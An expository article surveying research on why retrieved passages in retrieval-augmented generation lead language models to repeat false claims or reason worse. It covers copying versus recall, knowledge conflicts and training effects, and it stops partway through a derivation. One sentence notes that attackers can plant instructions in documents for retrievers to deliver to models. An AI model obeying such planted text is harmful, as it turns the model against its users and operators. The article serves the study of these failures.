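# Why retrieved text distorts a language model's reasoning

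## What retrieval adds to a language model's input

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a language model with a search system to answer questions. The search system fetches documents related to a question, a program places them in the model's input, and the model then writes an answer. AI search products work this way. RAG is useful because what a model learned in training goes out of date and covers rare subjects thinly, while an operator can add a document to a searchable collection without retraining the model.

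The added documents can also do harm. Models often repeat false statements from them, and sometimes reason worse with documents than without any. One explanation is that retrieved text differs from the model's training text. A rival explanation is that the model learned in training to rely on text in its input, because that text was usually right. Judging between them requires knowing what a model receives and what training rewards.

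### Next-token prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this distribution as $\Pr_\theta(\cdot \mid x_0,\ldots,x_i)$, where $x_0,\ldots,x_i$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The model's context is all the text it receives as input when it predicts a token.

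Training applies the same operation to text that already exists. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the negative logarithm of this product over a large body of text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that the model receives the true preceding text at every position during training, even where its own prediction would have been wrong. If a training document contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "is", that token adds $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.11.

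A model can reach the higher probability by drawing on a fact its weights already hold from other documents, or by copying the fact from an earlier sentence of the same document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines parametric knowledge as the knowledge a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. Researchers can probe it with closed-book questions, which the model answers with no retrieved passages. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, did this for every model they studied. They labelled each question separately for each model, as "easy" if the model answered it correctly and "hard" if it did not.

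The formula has one place for context and no separate place for sources, so a retrieved passage, the question and the operator's instructions all enter as tokens in a single sequence. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to this in *Unsupervised Information Refinement Training of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They argue that RAG aims for a good answer given the retrieved text, whereas pre-training (the long first phase of training, on general text) rewards predicting the entire sequence, so a model treats retrieved text as more prefix to continue rather than as a reference to consult. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, since a model could in principle learn from cues in the sequence, such as a heading or a website's name, to give some passages less weight.

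### The pipeline from question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, an operator assembles a collection of documents, called the datastore, and a program cuts the documents into passages short enough for several to fit in one prompt. Another program, the retriever, builds an index of the passages. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes two common kinds of index. Word-based indexes record how often each word occurs in a document. Neural indexes store each passage as a list of numbers computed by a neural network, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

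When the question arrives, the retriever compares it with the index and returns the closest passages. Yeh and Li searched a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens and took the top 20 documents for each question. A passage can be close to the question and still be false. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* that standard retrievers cannot verify a document before it enters the index. They add that retrievers that match by meaning tend to return passages that are on the right subject but don't answer the question.

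A program then merges the passages in some order and joins them to the question and an instruction, for example a request to answer from the documents below. The result is the prompt. Yeh and Li write the final step as

$$\hat{y} \sim p_\theta(Y \mid I, q, S_q)$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $q$ the question, $S_q$ the set of retrieved documents and $\hat{y}$ the answer that the model generates. Delete $S_q$ and the expression describes closed-book answering. The weights $\theta$ are identical in both cases, so any effect of retrieval on the answer, good or bad, has to come through the added text.

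Cutting and merging alter that text. Dai and colleagues observe that a snippet often loses its context, including the period or condition for which it was true. For example, a sentence that places the French government in Vichy is accurate in a chapter on 1940 but misleading without the year. Merged passages from different sources may also contradict one another, though each made sense in its original context. An attacker can also plant instructions in a document, hoping that a retriever will deliver them to a model.

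Language models have become less closely adapted to the retrievers they are used with. Asai and colleagues trace this history from DrQA, a 2017 system that joined word-based search to a separate question-answering network, through successors such as REALM and RETRO, which used architectures or training objectives designed for retrieval. Later, developers attached retrievers to finished general-purpose models without further training, and people often mean just this arrangement by RAG. A model used this way has not been trained specifically on prompts that contain retrieved text, which is one reason to suspect a mismatch between model and retriever.

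In agentic RAG, a newer variant that *Search-o1* (2025) describes, the model searches while writing its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that precedes a final answer. It issues a search when it lacks a fact, and the retrieved documents then appear in the middle of its reasoning.

### One question and four passages

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on questions such as "What is the capital of France?" It gave the models one-sentence documents of several kinds, and three of those sentences appear below. The sentence about Lyon is an added illustration; the paper's own off-target document was "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."

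| Passage | Text | What a careful reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The capital of France is Paris." | Answers Paris and can cite the passage |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Answers Paris and notes that the passage is wrong |
| Distractor | "Lyon, a large city in France, was once the capital of Roman Gaul." | Answers Paris from memory and notes that the passage does not settle the question |
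| Unrelated | "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Answers Paris from memory and sets the passage aside |

The Tokyo passage matches the wording of the question as closely as the Paris passage does, and a reader needs outside knowledge to tell that it is false. The Lyon passage is true, but it mentions France, a city and a capital, so a reader who only matches words could answer "Lyon".

Yeh and Li sort documents by a related scheme. Relevant documents contain the true answer or directly support it, distracting documents resemble the question in meaning but don't support the answer, and random documents do neither. The Tokyo passage would also count as distracting under these definitions. It should have its own category, because a counterfactual passage gives a false answer to the question, whereas a distractor doesn't answer it.

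The models in the experiment answered "Paris" to the true, off-target and neutral documents and "Tokyo" to the counterfactual one. "Tokyo" is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it looks, because Afendulev and colleagues had instructed the models to use a relevant document even when it conflicted with what they knew. The result doesn't establish whether a model would say "Tokyo" without that instruction. The researchers also kept only the runs in which the answer, and the model's later report of where it came from, matched expectations. This left 92 to 100% of runs in nearly every condition, but 81 to 82% for the smallest model with off-target documents, where most of the excluded runs were refusals. They needed a known answer to start from because they were studying how models report the source of an answer.

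The careful reader's answer also depends on its instructions. Yeh and Li hold that an ideal model should signal that evidence is missing and still answer when its own knowledge suffices, and the table uses that standard for the Lyon and snow passages. An operator may want a stricter standard. If an assistant must answer only from a company handbook and is given the snow passage, it should reply that the documents do not contain the answer.

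Context discrimination is the ability to tell correct and useful passages from false or useless ones and to weigh them accordingly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the common criticism that models often absorb noise and contradictions "without discrimination". This ability differs from scepticism. A model that ignored every passage would answer Paris in all four rows of the table, but it would fail on any event later than its training, even with the correct passage in its input. A fair test therefore needs both questions that the model can answer closed-book and questions that it cannot.

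The test also has to allow for cases where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A reader who has never heard of France has no reason to prefer Paris to Tokyo, and a model asked about an obscure village may likewise have no basis for choosing between answers. Xu and colleagues set an ambitious standard for passages of mixed quality: the model should extract the answer when the passages contain it, use its parametric knowledge to correct and complete passages that are partly wrong, and rely on that knowledge alone when the passages are on topic but don't contain the answer. The model can correct and complete a passage only if its weights hold more accurate or complete information than the passage.

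The Tokyo passage creates a knowledge conflict, in which a retrieved passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Some authors use the term more broadly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a taxonomy in which this case is a context-memory conflict. The taxonomy also includes inter-context conflict, in which passages contradict each other, and intra-memory conflict, in which inconsistencies within the weights lead the model to answer a question differently when it is reworded.

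### Distribution shift in content and in form

Here, a distribution assigns probabilities to texts. Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of text a model was trained on and the kind it receives in use. Papers on prompts and retrieval use the word "distribution" for two different things.

Retrieved text can also differ in content from what the model already knows. *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compares the distribution of the model's knowledge with the distribution of the retrieved texts, which it defines as the distribution a model would learn if the retrieved passages were its only training data. A gap between the two can be useful, because retrieval is meant to supply facts that lie outside the model's distribution. The gap is harmful when a passage contradicts something the model had right.

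A difference in form concerns how the text looks and where it sits. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, use "distribution" in roughly this sense. They studied prompts that string together worked examples of a task, and they write that such an input "significantly diverges from the pretraining distribution". They did not study retrieval, but snippets retrieved from unconnected sources are similarly disjointed when strung together. Their main result is a proof that, under mild assumptions, a model can learn a task efficiently from a prompt of worked examples despite the divergence, so form alone may not explain distorted reasoning.

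Retrieved text can differ from the training data in its claims or in its form. "The capital of France is Tokyo" is an ordinary English sentence, but its claim is far from anything in the training data. The fragment "…ital of France, Paris | Share this page | Next article" agrees with the training data on the facts, but it is cut off mid-word and runs into page links. Web text contains many such fragments, so the difference in form may be smaller than it appears. An experimenter can vary either the claim or the layout while holding the other fixed, and the results bear on different explanations.

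Difference in content is also an incomplete explanation. If training made a claim improbable, the model could just as well reject the passage that contains it. An account based on content still has to explain why the model so often accepts the passage.

### Two claims and a rival explanation

The first claim is that models treat retrieved text as correct by default, meaning that a statement's presence in a passage is enough to make a model likely to give it as an answer. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), a study of fact-checking, found models highly susceptible to misleading documents even when the content was plainly incorrect. However, Augenstein cites studies in which models often ignored context that conflicted with what they had learned, and reports that such conflicts are common in artificial test sets but rare in text that search systems actually retrieve. The default is therefore only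 a tendency, and the useful questions are how strong it is and what overrides it.

The second claim is that the mismatch with training data causes this trust and also changes how models reason. According to *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), models that receive documents often drop a workable line of reasoning from their own knowledge and then fail to build a new one from the evidence. This is a separate failure, because it can happen even when the model doesn't copy any false sentences. *Search-o1* suggests that the documents' form is one cause, since text that is long and partly irrelevant may break the flow of a reasoning trace.

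The rival explanation is that models trust context because it was usually reliable in their training data. The main evidence comes from *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), where small models trained on documents that repeated facts without error came to favour context over their own knowledge. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) also supports this explanation, describing how informative context during training shifts a model from storing information in its weights toward depending on context. If this is right, no mismatch is needed to explain the answer "Tokyo", because the model copies from context as it learned to do when that worked in training.

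The two explanations imply different remedies. If the problem is unfamiliar input, practice on retrieval-style prompts should help even when every passage is accurate. But if models have learned to trust the text they are given, accurate passages would only reinforce that trust, and the practice set has to include false ones. Some evidence fits either explanation. Xu and colleagues object that pre-training never explicitly teaches models to use retrieved text of "varied quality", but the missing lesson could be how to handle the unfamiliar prompt or how to handle unreliable passages. Each explanation may also be right about a different failure, with learned trust causing models to repeat falsehoods and unfamiliar input causing their reasoning to derail.

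## What training teaches a model about text in its context

Next-token prediction rewards copying from context, as it must if models copy because copying worked in training. For simple documents, one can estimate the size of this reward.

### Why repetition rewards copying

Suppose a document gives a person's birthplace twice. At the first mention, the model can predict the city only from its weights. At the second, it can also copy the city from the earlier sentence. Ordinary prose often repeats information this way. For example, a Wikipedia article on Einstein names relativity in its opening sentence and again two sentences later.

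Kim and colleagues built a corpus of invented biographies around this difference. They drew each birthplace from 200 cities. A model that knows nothing about a person can do no better than give the right city a probability of 1/200, which adds $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ to the loss. The university adds another 5.3, the field of study (one of 100) adds 4.6, and the birth date, which can fall on any day in two centuries, adds about 11.2. In a first paragraph about an unfamiliar person, these four facts therefore add about 26 to the loss. If a second paragraph repeats them, they add almost nothing for a model that copies them from the first.

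Recall from the weights also lowers the loss, at both mentions, but the model has to learn each person's facts separately. With 50,000 people and four facts each, the weights must store 200,000 facts. A single copying procedure works for everyone, including people who never appeared in training. Kim and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why copying developed before recall in their models.

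### An experiment with invented people

Researchers trained a small 8-layer transformer, the usual type of network for language models, from scratch on biographies of 50,000 people. They held out another 50,000 people for testing. Each person had a birth date, a birthplace, a university and a field of study. The researchers worded each fact in seven ways and used five for training, one for test passages and one for the test question, an unfinished sentence such as "Annika Klara Wickizer's story started on". Because the wordings differed, the model could not pass by reciting a memorised sentence.

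Every 100 training steps, the researchers sampled 200 people and computed four measures. In the table, $M$ is the model's output, $p_a$ the unfinished sentence about attribute $a$, and $v_a$ the true value. $C$ is a passage about the person mixed with paragraphs about two others, and $C'$ is a passage with random values $v'_a$ in place of the true ones.

| Measure | People tested | Share of answers for which |
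|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | In the training data | $M(p_a)=v_a$ |
| Context accuracy | Never seen in training | $M(C,p_a)=v_a$ |
| Parametric preference | In the training data | $M(C',p_a)=v_a$ |
| Context preference | In the training data | $M(C',p_a)=v'_a$ |

Each measure is an average over the four attributes and the sampled people. The two preferences can add up to less than 100%, since a model may give a third answer.

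The first experiment compared two versions of the corpus. In the single-mention version, no document described a person more than once. In the repeated version, each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, with all six paragraphs shuffled so that the model had to track whose birthplace it was copying.

Models trained on single mentions learned to recall facts but not to use context, and when a passage contradicted what they had learned, they always answered from their weights. Models trained on repeated mentions learned to do both, and in such conflicts they consistently gave the passage's answer. They did so despite knowing the facts well. Without a passage, the model trained on clean repetition gave the correct value an average probability of 0.998 for people in its training data, compared with 0.024 for unseen people.

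The model learned to copy early in training, before it could recall the facts. It may have kept copying because no later example in the clean corpus penalised it. The two mentions of a fact always agreed, so once the model knew the facts, copying and recall predicted the same value at every second mention.

The researchers then replaced values in the leading paragraph about a person with random alternatives, at a rate of 1, 5 or 10%, and left the later paragraph correct. Even at 1%, the model's preference shifted during training from the context towards its parametric knowledge as its recall improved.

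Even if only 1% of the earlier birthplaces are false, a model that recalls the city has a much lower loss than one that only copies it. The copying model does best by putting 99% on the copied city and spreading the rest over the other 199 cities, which gives an average loss of about 0.11 per birthplace. A model that recalls the city with a probability of 0.997, the average that Kim and colleagues measured in this condition, has a loss of about 0.003. On text with no false birthplaces, copying gives zero loss, so recall has no advantage at the second mention.

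As the model shifted towards recall, it became worse at using the passage. By the end of training with 1% false mentions, context accuracy on unseen people had fallen to 31.5%, although the passage contained the right answer and the weights contained nothing about the person. Kim and colleagues tracked the model's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Over time it moved from the value stated in the passage to the person's name, where recall starts, so the model was in effect using recall for people it had never learned about. They suggest that the copying mechanism received less and less training signal as recall improved, and that weight decay, which routinely shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then weakened it.

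### Why rare facts keep copying useful

Up to this point, everyone in the corpus appeared equally often, but real text mentions a few people constantly and most hardly at all. To imitate this, the researchers drew people from a Zipfian distribution, in which the person at frequency rank $r$ appears with a probability proportional to $1/r$. Among 50,000 people, the most frequent 5% receive about 74% of the mentions and the rarest 5% receive less than half of one percent. The model never learns the rare people well, so copying remains useful. Context accuracy on unseen people recovered to 84.0% at the lowest error rate and partly recovered at the others.

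| False earlier mentions | Context accuracy, people equally frequent | Context accuracy, Zipfian frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

In a conflict, the model's preference now depended on how frequently the person appeared. For the most frequent 5% of people, the model came to prefer its own knowledge, but for the rarest 5% it preferred the passage throughout training, sometimes even when it could recall the fact without the passage. This is close to a limited form of context discrimination. The model can't detect whether the passage is true, but it relies on the passage less where its own knowledge is strong.

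Uneven frequencies alone did not produce this pattern. Kim and colleagues grouped facts by the closed-book probability the model gave them and plotted parametric preference against that probability. With 1% false mentions, the fitted line had a slope of 0.334. Without them, the slope was 0.018, so the model followed the passage almost regardless of a fact's closed-book probability.

This balance is easily lost. When the researchers made the frequencies nearly equal by changing the $1/r$ rule to $1/r^{0.5}$, context use decayed again. With the much steeper $1/r^2$, closed-book recall never developed. Nor did it develop within the same 16,000 training steps when they raised the number of people in the clean repeated corpus to 100,000 or 200,000. The 1% figure comes from a small experimental setting, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold for web text.

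### The same measures on real training runs

Web text contains typos, outdated statements and errors, so on this account a model trained on it should not follow its context blindly. Kim and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies at many points during training. They gave the models false statements about real countries, such as "The capital of Argentina is Beijing", and then asked for the capitals. They also included 100 invented countries to test whether the models used their context.

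The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, developed in the same order as the small one. It learned to use context before it could recall capitals. When the context conflicted with its weights, it at first answered from the context and later from its weights. By the end of training, it gave the true capital in 87% of conflicts and the false one in 5%, but it still used passages about invented countries well. Smaller Pythia models changed in the same direction but less. OLMo-7B, an open model from another developer, followed a similar sequence but relied less on its weights at the end, giving the true capital in 55% of conflicts and the false one in 39%.

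These runs support the account but don't prove it, because the researchers did not alter the web text used in training. Capitals are also among the facts a model sees most often, and a false sentence about Beijing with nothing to back it up is easy to reject. Still, the larger base models (models with pre-training only) were fairly resistant to the falsehood on this test, which complicates the idea that pre-training alone makes models accept false text too readily.

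### What surrounds a document in pre-training

As *SkyLadder* (2025) describes, developers usually pack documents of different lengths into training sequences that fill the context window, the fixed number of tokens that a model processes at once. They put an end-of-sequence token at each document boundary. Some also add a mask that stops tokens in one document from attending to tokens in another.

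*In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) sampled 235 million web documents containing 306 billion tokens, or about 1,300 tokens per document. A window of 8,192 tokens therefore holds about six documents. Standard packing chooses them at random, and the paper notes that the earlier documents provide no signal for predicting the next one.

In standard pre-training, earlier text is thus very useful for predicting the rest of the same document but useless for predicting the next one. A prompt with retrieved passages fits neither case. The passages come from separate sources, like neighbouring documents in a packed window, but they share a subject and usually have no end-of-sequence token between them. A model may well process them as parts of a single document, in which case it would tend to copy from earlier passages as it does within a document. No experiment here tests directly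 whether models process them this way.

Shi and colleagues tested what happens when adjacent documents in the training window are related. They used a neural index to find each document's ten nearest neighbours, removed near-duplicates, and then chained the documents so that similar ones were usually adjacent and none appeared twice. In one of their examples, a document reports that FIFA set the World Cup prize money at \$42 million for 2022. If an earlier document in the window states that the prize had never exceeded \$10 million, the model can use it to predict the words "the highest so far", so training rewards using information from across document boundaries.

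They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters this way and compared them with models trained on randomly packed documents. They also compared them with models trained on documents placed directly beside their nearest neighbours, which resembles pre-training with retrieval built in. That method let popular documents recur in many context windows.

| Test | Random packing | Related packing | Document beside its nearest neighbours |
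|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, closed-book | 17.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| Natural Questions, ten retrieved documents | 28.5 | 32.2 | 20.1 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 49.3 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| TriviaQA, ten retrieved documents | 48.1 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| NQ-Swap | 39.6 | 45.8 | 42.1 |
| MemoTrap | 48.4 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the randomly packed model did slightly worse with retrieved documents than without them, while the model trained with related packing did better with them. This fits the mismatch explanation, because related packing makes training windows look more like retrieval prompts.

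NQ-Swap and MemoTrap test models on prompts that conflict with what they have learned, and a model scores well by following the prompt. In NQ-Swap, each passage has another name in place of the correct answer. Shi and colleagues count the higher scores as greater faithfulness to context, which is fair if the context is reliable. For a search product exposed to false pages, the same scores mean that the model repeats counterfactual passages more often. Training on retrieval-like input made the model better at using good passages and more likely to follow bad ones, much as the learned-trust explanation predicts. Some of the rise may just come from better reading, since related packing also raised scores on ordinary comprehension tests.

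The model trained with nearest-neighbour packing did worse than the one trained with random packing on both question sets, with and without retrieved documents, yet it followed conflicting prompts more often. Shi and colleagues blame overfitting to the recurring documents. Training can therefore make a model rely more on context without making it better at answering from it.

Near-duplicates are the extreme case of repetition. When the researchers left them in, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 7.3 to 8.3 on Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that a model with a near-copy in its window may simply copy from it.

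### Instruction tuning can push either way

After pre-training a model, developers usually fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Some of these pairs include a passage, which generally supports the response.

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of such passages by tuning each of three base models twice, once with a relevant passage before the sentences it supports and once without passages. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the loss covered only the response tokens. On questions whose passages conflict with common knowledge, Llama 3.1 followed the passage 72.3% of the time after tuning with passages and 60.7% after tuning without them. The difference was larger for Llama 2, at 75.1% against 54.1%.

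Tuning with passages also changed what the model attended to as it wrote. The passage received the most attention for 60.6% of generated tokens, compared with 23.6% after tuning without passages. Tuning with passages hurt closed-book performance, and Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the model learns to depend on passages and stores less in its weights. They got better overall results by keeping both versions and choosing between them based on whether a question came with a passage than by training a single model on a mixture.

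Kim and colleagues found an even larger shift when they tuned Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B on Tulu, a general instruction dataset. Pythia's context preference on false capitals rose from 5% to 78%, and OLMo's from 39% to 72%. The tuning mostly removed the tendency to favor memorized answers over the context that Pythia had developed during pre-training.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) report an apparently opposite result in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. They tuned Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia-6.9B on three datasets, but measured reliance on context throughout rather than only before and after. Their tests used altered biographies of real people, invented world events, and instructions to finish a famous saying with the wrong word. Reliance on context rose at first and then fell. For Llama 2 tuned on the Tulu dataset, it rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard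 benchmarks continued to improve. Reliance often peaked well before the model had seen all the tuning data once.

They trace the fall to examples in which the passage repeats something the model already knows. If a passage says that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, the model needs the passage to answer a question about her. If the passage says the same of Einstein, the model may be able to answer from memory. Early in tuning, examples like Emmy's have the higher loss and dominate the updates, which pushes the model to rely on the passage. Once the model handles those, examples like Einstein's dominate, and the model lowers their remaining loss by answering from memory.

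Goyal and colleagues also ruled out some simpler causes. Reliance on context still fell when they removed facts that overlapped with the tests, and when they tuned only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that came with context. Adding counterfactual examples helped mainly on tasks of the same type as those examples.

The two results on Pythia and Tulu are compatible. Reliance on context can rise and then fall during tuning but still end higher than it began, so measurements taken only before and after tuning would show a net gain. The size of that gain would depend on when tuning stopped and which facts the test used. The mechanisms are harder to reconcile. In Kim and colleagues' clean corpus, training on context that agreed with the weights did not weaken the preference for context, whereas Goyal and colleagues attribute the weakening to such agreement. Perhaps the difference lies in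 how much loss remains after copying from context. Copying predicts a repeated birth date almost perfectly, but it predicts a free-form answer about Einstein less well, so stored knowledge can reduce the loss further.

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at finding things in its context, even when the context doesn't conflict with what the model already knows. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in long irrelevant text and asked eight open models to retrieve it. Most did worse after instruction tuning. Much of the loss went away when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that label the user's turn and the model's, and left the weights and the hidden sentence the same. Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 92.1% of the keywords in the hidden sentence with the template and 95.8% without it.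 With the template in place, models paid less attention to the user's text. Wang and colleagues think this bias comes from tuning examples that a model can answer without the user's text.

The effect of instruction tuning depends on how the text presents a false fact. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The false fact appeared either in a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a short passage that also mentioned a career in the NBA. Base models followed the single sentence in 65 to 87% of cases, and tuned models in 22 to 37%. With the longer passage, tuned models followed the falsehood in 88 to 99% of cases, about as often as base models. The tuned models relied on largely the same attention heads as the base models, but tuning had changed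 how much influence those heads had.

The drop on single sentences conflicts with Kim and colleagues' result. The two studies' results differ even for the base models, since Pythia almost never accepted a false capital. The studies used different models, facts, prompts and scoring, and neither isolates which of these differences matters. The fuller passage is the more realistic test for retrieval, and the tuned models were only slightly less likely than the base models to accept its claims.

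### Trust without an unfamiliar prompt

Kim and colleagues' conflict test is evidence against the explanation that models copy a false passage because the input is unfamiliar. The model trained on clean repetition copied the false claim, even though the passage's sentences came from the same pool of templates as its training documents and only the claim was new. The prompt was less familiar to the model trained on single mentions, because none of its training documents described someone and then returned to the same person. If unfamiliar input caused the copying, this model should have copied more, but it answered from what it had learned in training.

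False mentions worked partly by making conflicts familiar, so a mismatch in content was part of the problem. But the training documents still had to contain errors. The model trained on clean repetition was given plenty of accurate documents in the right format, and they did not make it any more discriminating.

Kim and colleagues found more direct evidence by giving models a short second round of training. They took a model trained without false mentions and trained it for 500 more steps on 1,000 people, with false mentions included. It began to prefer its own knowledge where that knowledge was strong, and more so at higher error rates. When they took a model trained with 1% false mentions and trained it further on clean text, its preference for its own knowledge declined. Since changing the error rate was enough to raise or lower the models' trust in the text, the lesson about text of varied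 quality that Xu and colleagues found missing from pre-training seems to be at least partly about false passages.

The principle seems to hold beyond biographies. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzle games in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, sometimes stops working for good. In the normal state the key fails by bad luck 20% of the time. If the lock has changed with prior probability $\nu$, the probability that it has changed after $k$ failures is

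$$\pi(k)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

For $\nu = 0.05$ this gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The simulated player in the training games switched tools with these probabilities, and the trained models assigned the other tool probabilities of 22% and 56%. The models had learned from the data how much weight to give a prior belief relative to new evidence. The evidence was a failed action rather than a document, so the study supports the general idea but not any particular figure for retrieval.

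Widely used models may resemble Kim and colleagues' clean-trained model more than their balanced one. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single contradicting source at similar rates whether they were uncertain of the fact (97 to 100%) or certain of it (94 to 99%). Training on consistent text produced the same pattern in the small models. This similarity doesn't establish that consistent training text was the cause in the larger study, because the experimenters did not control what the five models were trained on.

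This balance could change later in training, during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes. In the puzzle games, it made models more decisive toward whichever choice was rewarded. The other tool's share fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. But when the right switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and the reward made switching even rarer. With four to eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs succeeded at the 1-in-232 level. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that reward can strengthen a behavior only if the model already does it often enough to succeed. If the same holds for retrieval, reward would rarely have a chance to reinforce answers that contradict a passage in a model that almost never gives them.

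## A probabilistic account of mixing retrieved text with learned knowledge

*A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu et al., ICLR 2025) gives the most explicit account of why a model accepts an improbable passage. Xu and colleagues describe the model as inferring what kind of text it has been given. A passage that is improbable under the model's usual inference is evidence against that inference, so the model shifts to one that fits the passage better.

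### A hidden concept behind each text

The idea goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although its developers did not explicitly train it to learn from examples.

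In Xie and colleagues' account, each training document has a hidden concept $z$ that governs how its text continues. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. The concept appears nowhere in the text, but a model that infers it predicts the next token better, so training rewards the inference. When predicting from a prompt, the model in effect averages over the concepts that could have produced it:

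$$p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})=\int_{\mathcal Z} p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1},z)\;p(z\mid x_{1:i-1})\,dz$$

Here $x_i$ is the next token, $x_{1:i-1}$ is the text before it, and $\mathcal Z$ is the set of all concepts. The first factor is the prediction under concept $z$, and the second is the probability of $z$ given the text so far.

Xie and colleagues tested the account on an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents, generated from five concepts. Small models trained on it learned from examples in a prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Models trained on a single concept did not learn from examples.

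Xu and colleagues apply this to a prompt that contains a list of retrieved passages, $R=\{r_1,\ldots,r_n\}$. They assume that the passages share a "retrieved concept" $z^*$, and they separate it from the rest of the average:

$$p(x_i\mid R,x_{1:i-1})=p(x_i\mid R,x_{1:i-1},z^*)\,p(z^*\mid R,x_{1:i-1})+\int_{\mathcal Z-\{z^*\}}p(x_i\mid R,x_{1:i-1},z)\,p(z\mid R,x_{1:i-1})\,dz$$

They interpret the first term as the contribution of the retrieved text and the second as that of the model's parametric knowledge. The remaining step is to find how the passages divide the weight between the two terms.

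### Measuring the gap between two distributions

The theory measures gaps with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Suppose that claims come from a distribution $P$ while a model predicts them with another distribution, $Q$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

is the average extra loss from predicting with $Q$ instead of $P$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, the same unit as the loss of 0.69 for a 50% prediction of "Paris". The divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree, and it is large if $Q$ gives a low probability to something that $P$ produces often. It also depends on the order of the two distributions.

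Xu and colleagues use two such divergences. The first compares $p_R$, the distribution of the retrieved text, with $p(r\mid z)$, the model's distribution over passages given one of its own concepts. The second compares $p_R$ with $p(r\mid z^*)$, the model's distribution over passages given the retrieved concept.

### How passages take weight from the model's own concepts

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a concept after reading is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the text:

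$$p(z\mid R,x_{1:i-1})\;\propto\;p(R,x_{1:i-1}\mid z)\,p(z)$$

Dividing every weight by the same number, $p(R,x_{1:i-1}\mid z^*)$, leaves their proportions unchanged. Each concept then has the weight $\exp(v(z))\,p(z)$, where

$$v(z)=\ln\frac{p(R,x_{1:i-1}\mid z)}{p(R,x_{1:i-1}\mid z^*)}$$

For the retrieved concept itself, $v$ is zero and the factor $\exp(v)$ is 1. For any other concept, the factor shows how well that concept predicted the text compared with $z^*$. (The first version of the paper writes $r(z)$ for $v(z)$, which is easy to confuse with a passage $r$.)

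Xu and colleagues then treat the passages as independent, so their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add up. They replace the sum over actual passages with $n$ times the average over $p_R$:

$$v(z)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p(r_j\mid z)}{p(r_j\mid z^*)}\approx n\,\mathbb E_{r\sim p_R}\!\left[\ln\frac{p(r\mid z)}{p(r\mid z^*)}\right]$$

Adding and subtracting $\ln p_R(r)$ inside the brackets splits the average into the two divergences:

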